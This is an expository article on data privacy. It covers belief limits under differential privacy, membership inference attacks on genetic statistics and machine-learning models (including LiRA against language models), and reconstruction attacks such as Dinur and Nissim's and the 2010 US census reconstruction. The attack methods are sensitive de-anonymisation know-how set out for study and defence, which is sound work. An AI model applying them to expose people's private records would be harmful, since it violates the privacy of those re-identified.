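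No limit on beliefs can therefore cover every release when δ is positive. With normal noise and μ = 1, a published count of 10 would multiply the odds by nearly 5,000, though such a release is almost impossible. A useful statement needs two parts, a limit and the probability that it holds. Kazan and colleagues supply one. If a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then for any δ′ larger than δ, the informed attacker's odds change by a factor of at most e^(ε′), with probability at least 1 − δ′, where

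$$\varepsilon' = \ln\frac{\delta' e^{\varepsilon} + \delta}{\delta' - \delta}.$$

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, if the data holder accepts a failure probability of 1%, ε′ is 1.0001, so the table of posteriors applies almost unchanged. With a failure probability of one in 100,000, the factor on the odds rises from 2.7 to 3.1, and with two in a million it rises to 6.4.

Kazan and colleagues give the example of a staff survey that asks whether employees feel supported by their manager. The manager thinks one employee is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" and knows that everyone else will answer "yes". With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0000001, the probability the manager assigns to a "no" from that employee stays between 47.5% and 52.5% with at least 99% probability. Kazan and colleagues suggest telling employees that this probability is unlikely to change by more than about two percentage points, which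 most people will find easier to judge than a value of ε.

Capping the probability of a large change in the odds does not work as a definition of privacy, because post-processing can raise that probability. Suppose Elif has HIV and answers twice with the 3/4 spinner. For an attacker who sees both answers, the odds at least double only if both are "yes", which has probability 9/16, or about 56%. For an attacker who ignores the second answer, the odds triple with probability 75%. A rule that capped the probability of the odds at least doubling at 60% would therefore allow the two answers together but not one of them alone.

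Kifer and colleagues fix the rule by taking the highest such probability over everything an attacker could compute from the release. The resulting curve is the trade-off function expressed in different units. For normal noise with μ = 1, an attacker has at most a 9% chance of reaching a correct conclusion whose likelihood ratio exceeds 9.

Data holders accept these complications because a small δ lets them answer many more questions. Kazan and colleagues consider answers with ε = 0.05 each and an attacker whose prior belief is 50%. If the ε values are added up, the limit on the posterior passes 80% after 28 answers. With δ = 0.000001 and a 95% guarantee, the limit passes 80% after 51 answers under a standard rule that allows for the noise partly cancelling out, and after 96 under the best possible general rule.

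An agency that publishes monthly statistics and wants no attacker's probability to rise by more than 20 points in a year has a total privacy budget of ε = 0.81. Under simple addition, each release can have ε = 0.068. If the agency allows a small δ and a 1% chance of failure, each can have ε = 0.135.

### Belief limits when one person replaces another

Kazan and colleagues use add-or-remove neighbours, so their attacker has only two datasets to tell apart, one with the target and one without. Under replace-one, the dataset without Elif contains someone else in her place, and the attacker may not know who. Sørensen and colleagues worked out this case in September 2026. Their attacker knows all but one of the people in a dataset of fixed size and also knows the whole population from which the last one comes. When the limit holds, it has the same form as before:

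$$\frac{1}{p + (1-p)e^{\varepsilon}} \le \frac{\text{posterior}}{\text{prior}} \le \frac{1}{p + (1-p)e^{-\varepsilon}}.$$

With ε = 1, the probability can grow by a factor of at most 2.67 from a prior of 1% and at most 1.46 from a prior of 50%.

The difference is in how often the limit can fail. Each possible replacement has its own small set of releases for which the likelihood ratio is too large. In the worst case these sets do not overlap, and the failure probability can be as high as δ times the number of possible replacements. If δ is one in a million and there are a million possible replacements, this bound is 1 and guarantees nothing.

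Sørensen and colleagues argue that real failures are much rarer, since the sets overlap and an extreme ratio for one candidate can disappear in the average over all of them. For normal noise, they derived the exact probability that a release falls in at least one of the sets. They then simulated a population of 100 people, each with one random attribute, and put 90 of them in the dataset. The theoretical ceiling was about 1.5%, and the limit failed about a hundred times less often. The difference disappeared when only one person was left outside the dataset. Because rare failures take too long to simulate, Sørensen and colleagues tested no δ below 0.08, which is thousands of times larger than the values people use in practice. The simulations therefore show that the ceiling is loose, but not how loose it would be in a real release.

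### What the worst case covers

The definition applies to every pair of neighbouring datasets, including ones the hospital would never collect, so ε is a limit for the most exposed person in the most revealing dataset. Most people usually face less risk. Under pure differential privacy, the limit also covers every release, whatever noise is drawn. With a positive δ, it covers most releases, with the qualifications above.

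Differential privacy's guarantee holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and any side information, including data published years later and the mechanism's source code. For the 2010 census, by contrast, the Census Bureau swapped some households' records and kept details such as how many it swapped secret. Kifer and colleagues object that such secrecy prevents statisticians from correcting for the distortion and makes mistakes hard to find. They cite an analysis that found errors of up to 15% in published figures on men and women over 65 and attributed them to the software used to protect the data.

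Anyone using differential privacy must choose the privacy unit, which is how much of a person's data the guarantee covers. Kazan and colleagues report that organisations often choose everything about one user, or everything about one user on one day, and that some choose a single action. In their example, a subscription service publishes daily statistics with ρ = 0.01 per user per day, and an attacker starts with a 50% belief that a particular person subscribes. With 99% probability, the attacker's posterior is at most 83% after a week and 96% after a month. This limit passes 99% after 58 days. Each daily figure is strongly protected, but the guarantee gives almost no protection to someone who subscribes for a year.

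Records that depend on each other cause a related problem. Kifer and colleagues prove that the limit on tests still holds for an attacker who is unsure about other people's records and believes they are linked in any way, as long as the two hypotheses differ only in Elif's record. In her household, the hypotheses "Elif has the disease" and "Elif does not" differ in four records, so the limit for a single record does not apply. An attacker who declares her ill only if all four people answer "yes" has a true positive rate of 32% and a false positive rate of 0.4%. For a single record, the spinner's ε of ln 3 would allow a true positive rate of at most 1.2% at that false positive rate. The limit for a group of four, with an ε of 4 ln 3, covers this test.

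## Membership inference

A limit on how accurate any test can be is also a limit on how well an attacker can decide whether Elif's record is in the data. To measure how well attackers do against a particular release, researchers build a test and score it in a repeated experiment called the membership game.

### The membership game

The game has an attacker and a referee who controls the data.

1. The referee draws a dataset from a population and leaves one place in it free.
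2. The referee tosses a coin. On heads the target's record takes the free place, and on tails the record of another person, drawn at random, takes it.
3. The mechanism runs on the dataset and produces the release.
4. The attacker sees the release and the target's record, and guesses how the coin fell.

An attacker who ignores the release wins half the time, which is the baseline. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which a coin toss, made after the mechanism has run, decides whether the attacker receives a random record from the dataset or one from outside it. Tossing the coin after the release means that only one release is needed, and the game measures average success over many people. Repeating the whole game with the same target measures the risk to that person.

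The result also depends on what the attacker knows about everyone else. Suppose the hospital publishes that two of its six patients are over 65. The attacker knows that Elif is 67 and that a fifth of the population is over 65, but knows nothing about the other patients. If Elif is one of the six, exactly one of the other five is over 65, which has a probability of 41%. If a random person is there instead, two of the six random patients are over 65, which has a probability of 25%. The likelihood ratio is 5/3, so a prior of 50% that she is a patient becomes 62.5%.

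An informed attacker knows the other five records, of which one belongs to someone over 65, so a published count of two means the sixth patient is over 65 too. Elif is certain to be over 65, while another patient in that place would have a 20% chance, so the ratio is 5 and the posterior is 83%. If the place were left empty on tails, the count would then be one, and the attacker would know for sure whether Elif was included. De Fondeville points out that every exact statistic has this weakness if the target's record changes it. For the attacker who knows only the population, uncertainty about the other patients hides Elif much as added noise would.

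### Detecting a genome in published averages

In a large dataset, each published share is close to the population's, so the likelihood ratio from any one of them is close to 1. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that tens of thousands of such shares can together identify a member with near certainty. They mainly wanted a forensic method for detecting a suspect's DNA in a sample left by many people. But genetic studies of disease publish the same kind of data, namely the share of patients' DNA that carries a given variant at each of several hundred thousand positions where people commonly differ.

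At each position, write Y for the target's own share, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because people carry two copies of most of their DNA. Write M for the share in the mixture and R for the share in a reference population of similar ancestry. The score is

$$D = |Y - R| - |Y - M|,$$

which is positive when the target is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. If R is 40%, M is 41% and the target has the variant on both copies, D is 0.60 − 0.59 = 0.01. If the target has it on neither copy, D is −0.01. The test averages D over all positions and divides by the standard error of that average.

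A slightly different score makes it easier to see why so many weak signals add up. Let p be a variant's share in the population, x̄ its published share among n patients and y the target's value, and score each position by (y − p)(x̄ − p). For an outsider, this product is zero on average, with a standard deviation of v/√n, where v is the variance of one person's value. For a member it averages v/n, because the member's own value makes up one nth of x̄. Over d independent positions the averages add up to dv/n, while the standard deviation grows only to v√(d/n), since chance errors partly cancel. The gap between members and outsiders, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

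$$\frac{dv/n}{v\sqrt{d/n}} = \sqrt{d/n}.$$

For a study of 1,000 patients, this gives the following rates.

| Published shares | Gap in standard deviations | Members detected at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 53% |
| 25,000 | 5 | 97% |

These figures assume exact shares, a perfectly known population and independent positions. Positions close together on a chromosome tend to vary together, so an attacker needs more positions in practice.

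Homer and colleagues tested their method on DNA they had mixed themselves. In all six mixtures with more than 40 people, the test identified every contributor without a false alarm, even when each person tested had supplied only about 0.1% to 0.25% of the DNA. It separated contributors from outsiders just as well with a tenth of the 500,000 positions. In simulations, 10,000 to 50,000 positions were enough when the target supplied between 10% and 0.1% of the mixture. However, the test raised false alarms for relatives in mixtures of two people. A parent's genome was enough to show that a child's DNA was present, so an attacker does not always need the target's own genome. The reference population has to match the mixture's ancestry, or an outsider who shares that ancestry will look like a contributor.

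Before 2008 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published such statistics in an open database, as a workshop report by its genome institute, NHGRI, recounts. After the Homer paper the NIH put them behind controlled access, and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, also restricted them. *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018) explains why the NIH reopened most of them in November 2018. Consultations had found large benefits for research and a low risk to participants, and the NIH knew of no one who had used the method outside research. The restriction had also been only partial, because journals kept printing the results. Statistics from studies of isolated populations, or of rare or stigmatizing traits, stayed under controlled access.

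From 2009 onwards, critics objected that the risk looked high only because the tests assumed as many members as outsiders. If an attacker screens ten million people against a study of 1,000 patients at a false positive rate of one in 10,000, about 1,000 outsiders test positive, at least as many as the members. The objection is serious for weak tests but less so for a genome. With 50,000 independent positions, the gap between members and outsiders is about seven standard deviations, so the attacker could lower the false positive rate to one in ten million and still detect 97% of members. This calculation is optimistic because it relies on the extreme tails of the normal distribution, and Homer and colleagues did not consider their p-values accurate below about one in a million.

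### Distorted averages and linked attributes

Homer's test assumes that the published averages are correct apart from measurement error, which leaves open whether an agency could defeat it by distorting them. Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, gave an attack that works on any release whose averages are roughly right, and that needs only one other person's record for comparison. Code every yes/no attribute as +1 or −1. Let q be the published averages, y the target's record and z the record of a random person from the same population. With d attributes, the attacker declares the target a member if

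$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} (y_j - z_j)\,q_j > \sqrt{8d\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

An outsider's record resembles the release no more than z does, so the sum is zero on average and exceeds the threshold with probability at most δ. This holds however badly the mechanism distorted the averages, as long as the outsider and the comparison person are drawn independently from the same population and the attributes in that population are independent.

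The attack needs a much larger release, with d of the order of n², whereas an attacker with exact averages and a large reference group needs only the order of n. This is because the earlier score subtracts p, the population's shares, and leaves only small deviations of about 1/√n. Without p, chance differences between y and z multiply the full averages, and the resulting noise is about √n times larger. Suppose there are 100 people, shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a δ of one in a million. By the formula above, a typical member passes the threshold once the release covers about 2.5 million attributes. An attacker who knew the population's shares exactly would need about 2,300.

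A mechanism can also publish roughly correct averages using only a small random subsample, so that the data of everyone outside the subsample have no effect on the release. For this reason, Dwork and colleagues can guarantee only that the attack detects at least one member for mechanisms in general. If the release depends on the data only through the averages, the attack detects each member with probability at least 1 − δ. Stopping the attack takes nearly as much noise as differential privacy requires.

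Attributes in real populations are rarely independent. Income depends on age and occupation, for example, and a test that treats them as separate evidence counts part of the same fact twice. Oakley, Stites and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release*, instead give the attacker a Bayesian network, a model in which the probabilities for each attribute depend on a few others. The attacker starts from a prior of 50% and computes

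$$\frac{P(\text{member} \mid \text{release})}{P(\text{not a member} \mid \text{release})} = \frac{P(\text{published totals} \mid \text{target and } n-1 \text{ random people})}{P(\text{published totals} \mid n \text{ random people})}.$$

The ratio of 5/3 for the hospital's count of patients over 65 is this calculation for a single attribute. Oakley and colleagues proved that the method gives the same answers as the standard likelihood-ratio test when attributes are independent.

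Oakley and colleagues scored the attacks by the area under the curve (AUC), here the chance that a random member scores higher than a random outsider. On a textbook network about lung disease, the Bayesian attack reached 0.763 and the test that assumes independence reached 0.652. On a network of interacting proteins, they reached 0.906 and 0.851. On a third network, called "survey", the Bayesian attack did no better than the test. On the lung disease data, it kept its advantage even when the attacker had to learn the network from only ten outside records. The datasets were tiny, with fewer records than columns, because the exact calculation becomes slow as records are added. The attack has not yet been tried on releases with added noise, the usual defence, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain.

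### Shadow models and the likelihood-ratio attack

A classifier tends to be more confident on the records it was trained on than on new ones. Song and Mittal's *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* describes an attack that Shokri and colleagues based on this difference in 2017. The attacker trains several shadow models to imitate the target model, using chosen data so that the members are known. The attacker then uses the shadow models' outputs on members and non-members to train another classifier to tell the two apart. In 2018 Yeom and colleagues proposed a test that takes much less computation. The attacker flags a record as a member when the target model's loss on it, which is a penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions, falls below a fixed threshold.

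Using one loss threshold for all records works badly, because some records are easy for the model whether or not it was trained on them. Carlini and colleagues tried the loss test on a model trained on 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, with another 25,000 as outsiders. The test was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where it was most confident of membership, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, all were outsiders. The test could therefore recognise some outsiders reliably, but attackers usually want to identify members.

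The LiRA attack compares the model's confidence on a particular record with the confidence of models trained with and without that record.

1. Draw a dataset similar to the target model's training data.
2. Train one shadow model on that dataset with the target's record added, and another without it.
3. Ask both models how probable they think the record's true label is. Convert each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)).
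4. Repeat the first three steps many times, which gives one set of scores from models that saw the record and one from models that did not.
5. Fit a normal distribution to each set.
6. Compute the same score on the target model, and divide its density under the first distribution by its density under the second.

The attacker flags the record if the resulting estimate of the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. Step 3 converts probabilities to log-odds because raw probabilities pile up near 0 and 1, whereas their log-odds are roughly normal. Fitting a normal curve also lets the attacker estimate the tails from fewer models. One set of shadow models can serve every target if each model is trained on a random half of the data, since about half of them will then have been trained on any given record.

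Suppose a photograph's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, whether or not it was in the training data. An unusual photograph scores 2 on average if left out of training and 5 if included. If the target model gives it 5, the likelihood ratio is e^4.5, or about 90. An easy photograph scores 8 on average if left out and 8.5 if included. If the target model gives it 8.5, the ratio is only about 1.13, but a single threshold would flag it first because its score is higher.

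With 256 shadow models, Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Accuracy | Members detected at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with a trained classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Shadow models, applied only to unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, LiRA detected 27.6% of members at the same false positive rate. A version that needs less compute trains only models that have not seen the target, and it loses at most a fifth of the detections. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data, so a developer can monitor the risk without running the attack. But because the ratio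 describes the whole dataset, it can't show which people are exposed.

### Choosing a score

Accuracy in the game, with members and outsiders in equal numbers, is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{2}.$$

The additive advantage is accuracy minus the baseline of one half, so LiRA's accuracy of 63.8% is an advantage of 13.8 percentage points. Both measures treat false positives and false negatives as equally bad. At the threshold where LiRA flags 8.4% of members and 0.1% of non-members, its accuracy is only 54%, but each positive result multiplies the odds that the person is a member by 84. An attacker who wants to be sure about a few people would choose that threshold over the most accurate one.

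The AUC avoids choosing a threshold by averaging the true positive rate over all false positive rates, including those above 50%, which are useless to most attackers. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical attacks, adapted here to a million members and a million non-members. Attack A identifies 1,000 members without error and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B does slightly better than chance, by the same margin for everyone.

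| Score | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.025% | 50.025% |
| Additive advantage | 0.025 points | 0.025 points |
| AUC | 0.5005 | 0.50025 |
| True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.001% | 0.101% | 0.001% |

Attack A exposes 1,000 people completely and B exposes nobody, but the first three scores barely distinguish them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, A scores only twice as high as B, because coin tosses contribute half of its detections. The ratio reaches 100 only at 0.001%. The mechanism that publishes each record with probability 1/1,000 gives an attacker the same kind of success as A. De Fondeville suggests checking what the best attack achieves with no false positives. If it detects anyone, the mechanism sometimes reveals membership with certainty, which he calls a catastrophic failure.

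An attack's results at low false positive rates better reveal exposed individuals, but measuring them takes many test records. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, an attack would wrongly flag an average of 0.25 records among 25,000 non-members, so any such estimate rests on repeated runs. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes along with any single number. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* also recommends reporting precision, the share of records flagged as members that are members, at several realistic ratios of members to non-members.

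### Strong attacks on language models

LiRA needs many shadow models, and training even one large language model takes a lot of computation. Most researchers therefore tried attacks that need less computation, but these often did no better than guessing. Some reported an AUC of about 0.8 by treating text from before a model's training cutoff as members and later text as non-members. But older and newer texts differ in other ways, so the attack may only have distinguished old text from new.

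In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the strong version of the attack. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on text from C4, a large collection of web pages. For each experiment they took a pool of up to 100 million texts and trained each model on a random half, so that members and non-members came from the same source. They used 128 shadow models per attack, since doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%. The main experiment followed common practice for large models, with a single pass through the data and about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

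| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack clearly beats guessing, but its AUC stays below 0.7, and larger models are not consistently more exposed. Hayes and colleagues had expected AUC to stay roughly flat as model size grew, and could not fully explain its drop at 489 million parameters. With the training data fixed at about 8.3 million texts, larger models were steadily easier to attack. Repeated passes over the training data also made models easier to attack. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. Ten passes raised the AUC of a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797.

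The average again hides differences between records. Longer texts and those used late in training were easier to detect. For many texts the attack did little better than a coin toss, and its result could flip when the researchers changed the random seed that sets the training order. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which is modest for the most confident guesses among some 14 million texts. If only one candidate in 100 were a member, guesses with the same ratio would be right 2.4% of the time.

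Hayes and colleagues also found that a high membership score did not predict extraction in this experiment, although earlier work had treated both attacks as signs of the same memorization. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of those 1,000 texts and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. The easiest member to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The models are small by commercial standards, and much larger models, or models trained further on a small private dataset, may behave differently. When Carlini and colleagues used LiRA on a small language model that had made 20 passes over its data, the attack detected 1.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

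### When membership matters

The harm from a correct guess depends on what membership reveals. Song and Mittal give the example of a model trained on a hospital's records, where membership means having been a patient there. The harm is greater if the records come from a clinic that treats only addiction or HIV.

Domingo-Ferrer doubts that membership inferences often succeed. If the training data cover only a sample of the population, he argues, a target can plausibly deny being in it, because the matching record may belong to someone else with the same age, sex and postcode. If the data cover everyone, learning that someone is in them reveals nothing new. The first argument holds when the attacker knows only a few common characteristics, but fails when the attacker has the target's whole genome, which no stranger shares. Deniability is also a matter of degree, and an insurer that refuses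 people above some level of risk can act without being certain that they are in the data. The second argument depends on which population is meant, because a dataset can cover all of one population and only a small sample of another. A clinic's list covers all its patients but few of the people an attacker might wonder about, so finding someone on it does reveal something new.

A census aims to count every resident, so learning that it counted Elif tells an attacker almost nothing, and no real event corresponds to the game's coin toss. Membership in one of its categories may still be private, and de Fondeville notes that an attacker can aim the same test at any subgroup, such as the people with a particular diagnosis or in a particular region. Domingo-Ferrer describes how this becomes an attack on an unknown characteristic. The attacker writes one version of Elif's record for each possible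 value, such as with HIV and without, and tests which version is in the data. In the game, tails then puts in Elif's own record with one value changed instead of somebody else's record. For a dataset that covers everyone, the membership score indicates how well the release protects the contents of a record.

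## Reconstruction

Reconstruction attacks usually treat the published numbers as equations, with the records as unknowns, and solve them. An attacker who can test whether a record is in the dataset could in principle rebuild all of it by testing every possible record, but for most datasets that would take far too long.

### Dinur and Nissim's attack

The hospital's exact HIV count revealed Elif's status only to someone who knew the other five patients' statuses. Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 that an attacker who starts with no records can recover almost all of them from enough counts, even inaccurate ones.

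Their database has one entry per person, d₁ to dₙ, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The attacker names any set of people q and receives a number a_q that differs from the true count by at most E. The attack has three steps:

1. Choose about n(log n)² sets at random, tossing a coin for each person, and ask for the count in each set.
2. Find numbers x₁ to xₙ, each between 0 and 1, that agree with every answer to within E.
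3. Round each number to 0 or 1.

Written out, the second step requires that for every set q

$$\left|\sum_{i \in q} x_i - a_q\right| \le E.$$

This is a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Computers can solve linear programs with thousands of unknowns, but searching directly for zeros and ones is generally much slower. A solution always exists because the true entries satisfy every inequality.

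The hospital has only six patients, so we can do this by hand. Suppose each answer may be wrong by up to 1 and the attacker asks four questions.

| People counted | True count | Answer | What the attacker can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben, Elif | 2 | 2.9 | total is at least 1.9 |
| Anna, Ben | 1 | 0.1 | total is at most 1.1 |
| Anna, Elif | 1 | 0.1 | total is at most 1.1 |
| Ben, Carla, David, Frank | 1 | 0 | total is at most 1 |

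Adding the second and third rows counts Anna twice and gives at most 2.2. Subtracting the first row leaves at most 0.3 for Anna. The values for Ben and Elif then sum to at least 1.6, and since neither can exceed 1, each is at least 0.6. The last row leaves at most 0.4 for Carla, David and Frank together. Every solution therefore rounds to "yes" for Ben and Elif and "no" for the other four. This is correct for all six people, although every answer was off by 0.9 or more.

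The errors in this example happened to help the attacker. If the hospital had answered 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the attacker had still allowed for an error of 1, the inequalities would have been too loose to determine anyone's status. With many people and many random questions, the attack no longer depends on the errors being favorable.

### Why the threshold is the square root of n

Suppose a database records a yes or no for each of 10,000 people. Each question is about the number of yeses in a group of them, and every answer is within 2 of the true count. Consider a guess at the whole database that contains 250 false yeses and 250 false noes. A random group includes about half of these 500 errors, and the false yeses among them mostly cancel the false noes. The difference between the guess's count and the true count averages zero, with a standard deviation of √500/2, or about 11. The attacker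 keeps the guess only if its count is within 2 of the answer, which requires the count to be within 4 of the truth. It is that close for about 31% of random groups.

The chance that this guess survives 6,000 questions is about one in 10^3030. Guesses with more errors are even less likely to survive, and there are about 10^3010 (2^10,000) possible databases, so almost certainly no guess with 500 or more errors survives. Any guess that does survive is then right for more than 95% of people. Dinur and Nissim's proof also has to rule out the fractional solutions of the linear program, which is one reason they ask more questions than this.

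Now suppose the error can be as large as 100, the square root of 10,000. The attacker has to keep any guess whose count is within 200 of the truth. Even if a guess is wrong about everyone, with half the errors in each direction, its count is typically off by only about 50, so random questions rule out almost no guesses. In general, the count for a guess with k errors, split the same way, is off by about √k/2. If the noise grows more slowly than √n, random questions can therefore rule out guesses that are wrong about a fixed share of the people once n is large enough.

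An attacker with unlimited time can overcome much more noise by asking how many people are marked "yes" in each of the 2ⁿ sets of people. If every answer is within E of the true count, the attacker can choose any guess at the data whose counts are also within E of every answer. One of the sets contains exactly the people the guess wrongly marks "no". The true count for this set is its size, and the guess's count is zero. Both are within E of the same answer, so the set has at most 2E people. The same argument shows that at most 2E people are wrongly marked "yes", so the guess has at most 4E errors. With 10,000 people and answers off by at most 100, the attacker recovers at least 96% of the entries.

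The theorem assumes that the attacker can ask about any set of named people, that the number of questions is at least of the order of n, and that no answer is off by more than E. The limit on errors is the easiest to relax, since an attacker facing an occasional large error can look for the values that best fit the answers overall. The assumption about the number of questions is essential, because less noise is enough when there are far fewer than n questions. The noise that Blum and colleagues required for T questions grows roughly with √T, so it reaches the order of √n when T is about n, the number of people.

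Statistical offices publish counts by place, age and sex, not answers to questions about random sets of named people. Domingo-Ferrer points out that many different databases may fit the same published statistics. Researchers therefore have to test real tables to find out whether they determine the records behind them.

### The 2010 US census

The 2010 census covered 308,745,538 people, and the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from it, nearly 500 per person. Before tabulating, the Bureau swapped some households' records between places. It kept the swapped file confidential and released individual records only as a 10% sample that identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it published tables for single census blocks, some of which have one resident.

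Abowd, Adams and colleagues, in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023; final version 2025), tried to reconstruct the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each record in the swapped file, using 34 of the 180 sets of tables. They wrote every published count as a sum over unknown records and used commercial software to find whole-number solutions.

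One block in Alabama had 16 residents. A table of sex by age shows exactly one man aged 67 to 69, the corresponding table for White residents also shows one, and a third table shows that nobody in the block is Hispanic. Together they imply that this man is recorded as White and non-Hispanic, a combination that no single table gives. A neighbour who knows a 68-year-old man there can learn his recorded race and ethnicity from the tables. The other 15 records can be worked out in the same way, and only one set of 16 records fits all the tables.

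Abowd and colleagues checked the reconstructed records against the confidential files. The 38 age groups are single years up to 21 and mostly five-year bands after that.

| Share of rebuilt records that agree on all five characteristics | With exact age | With age groups |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped file behind the tables | 48.5% | 95.2% |
| Original census responses | 46.6% | 91.9% |

An outside attacker has no confidential file to compare with, but can calculate the maximum difference between any two solutions for a block. For 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, that difference is zero when age is in groups, so the attacker knows that the rebuilt records are identical to those in the swapped file. This holds for 99% of people in blocks with fewer than ten residents, 72% in blocks of 10 to 49, and 11% in blocks of 100 to 249. Using 34 sets of tables instead of 32 raised the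 number of people in blocks with a unique solution from 83 million to 97 million.

The rebuilt records have no names, so the researchers then linked them to each of two lists of named people. One list combined commercial databases that the Bureau had bought between 2009 and 2011. The other took names, addresses, sexes and ages from the census itself, to represent an attacker with excellent information. A putative re-identification is a match on block, sex and age. It is confirmed if the race and ethnicity on the rebuilt record agree with what the named person reported.

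| | Commercial lists | List taken from the census |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 286.7 million | 276.0 million |
| Putative re-identifications | 166.1 million (57.9%) | 267.8 million (97.0%) |
| Confirmed re-identifications | 68.5 million (23.9%) | 208.5 million (75.5%) |
| Confirmed as a share of putative | 41.2% | 77.9% |

The commercial lists did worse largely because they were inaccurate. Only 37% of their entries matched a census record on person, block, sex and age group.

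### Reconstruction against guessing

Critics had challenged earlier versions of these figures. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, filled census blocks with randomly simulated people and found that chance alone produced many matches. For example, if 3% of the population are women aged 30 to 34, a block of 50 people has a 78% chance of containing at least one, so a simulated woman of that age will usually match someone. They also calculated that assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be correct for 77.8% of people. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, made this kind of guess using the 2010 tables and called it a "non-attack" because it used only the general inferences that a census is meant to support.

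The later paper supports the critics on the national figures. Guessing each block's most common race and ethnicity is right for 76.6% of matches with the census list, compared with 77.9% for the reconstruction. With the commercial lists, guessing is right more often, at 45.9% compared with 41.2%. The national rates are therefore almost no evidence about disclosure.

Abowd and colleagues reply that accuracy averaged over everyone is the wrong measure. In a block of nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing that everyone is White is right nine times out of ten, but it is always wrong about the one person whose answer the neighbours' answers do not reveal. They therefore concentrated on people whose race and ethnicity differ from the most common in their block, who live in blocks with only one solution, and whose combination of sex and age group is unique in the block.

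| | Commercial lists | List taken from the census |
|---|---|---|
| People in this group | 908,000 | 3.36 million |
| Matched to a rebuilt record | 587,000 | 2.42 million |
| Matches with the right race and ethnicity | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Right when guessing the commonest | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Right when guessing in proportion to the block's mix | 20.9% | 20.2% |

The reconstruction also beat guessing outside this group. For almost 24 million people who differ from their block's majority and live in blocks of fewer than 100 people, it was right more than half the time, at least 32 percentage points better than guessing in proportion.

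This is strong evidence that the tables exposed individual answers, since removing someone who is alone in their sex and age group would leave no record to match. Abowd and colleagues did not run that comparison, because it would have meant repeating the swapping, tabulation and attack for each person removed. An attacker's share of correct matches among unusual-looking records may also be lower than 95%, because the researchers used people's true answers to decide who differed from their neighbours. An attacker sees only the rebuilt records, and swapping will have attached some of the unusual-looking ones to people who in fact resemble their neighbours.

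The exposed group is also small. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, put it at 0.3% of the population for the commercial lists. How much that should worry an agency depends on whether it must protect the average respondent or each one, and US census law protects each one. Race and ethnicity are also only mildly sensitive. Abowd and colleagues mention other sensitive attributes in the tables they did not use, such as whether a child is adopted or an older person lives alone, but they did not try to reconstruct them.

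Muralidhar (2022) raises a different objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*. He argues that practically infinitely many reconstructions are possible, each assigning different identities to the records, so a result based on one of them is easy to refute. By then, the Bureau had reported 179 million re-identifications. Domingo-Ferrer, who wrote a further critique with Muralidhar in 2023, shares the concern.

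The number of solutions can be enormous even when they hardly differ. If 300 blocks had two possible solutions each and every other block had one, there would be 2^300 national reconstructions, more than 10^90. Abowd and colleagues therefore measured how much solutions can differ. With age in groups, at most 20.1% of all records could change, and only in race or ethnicity. Exact age can vary further within each group, but linking the records to names does not depend on it. Muralidhar's objection fails in blocks with a single solution, but it still has force in large blocks, where few people have a unique solution.

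Uniqueness also applies only to the swapped file. In blocks of fewer than ten people, 99.9% of the reconstructed records matched the swapped file, but only 74.0% matched the original responses.

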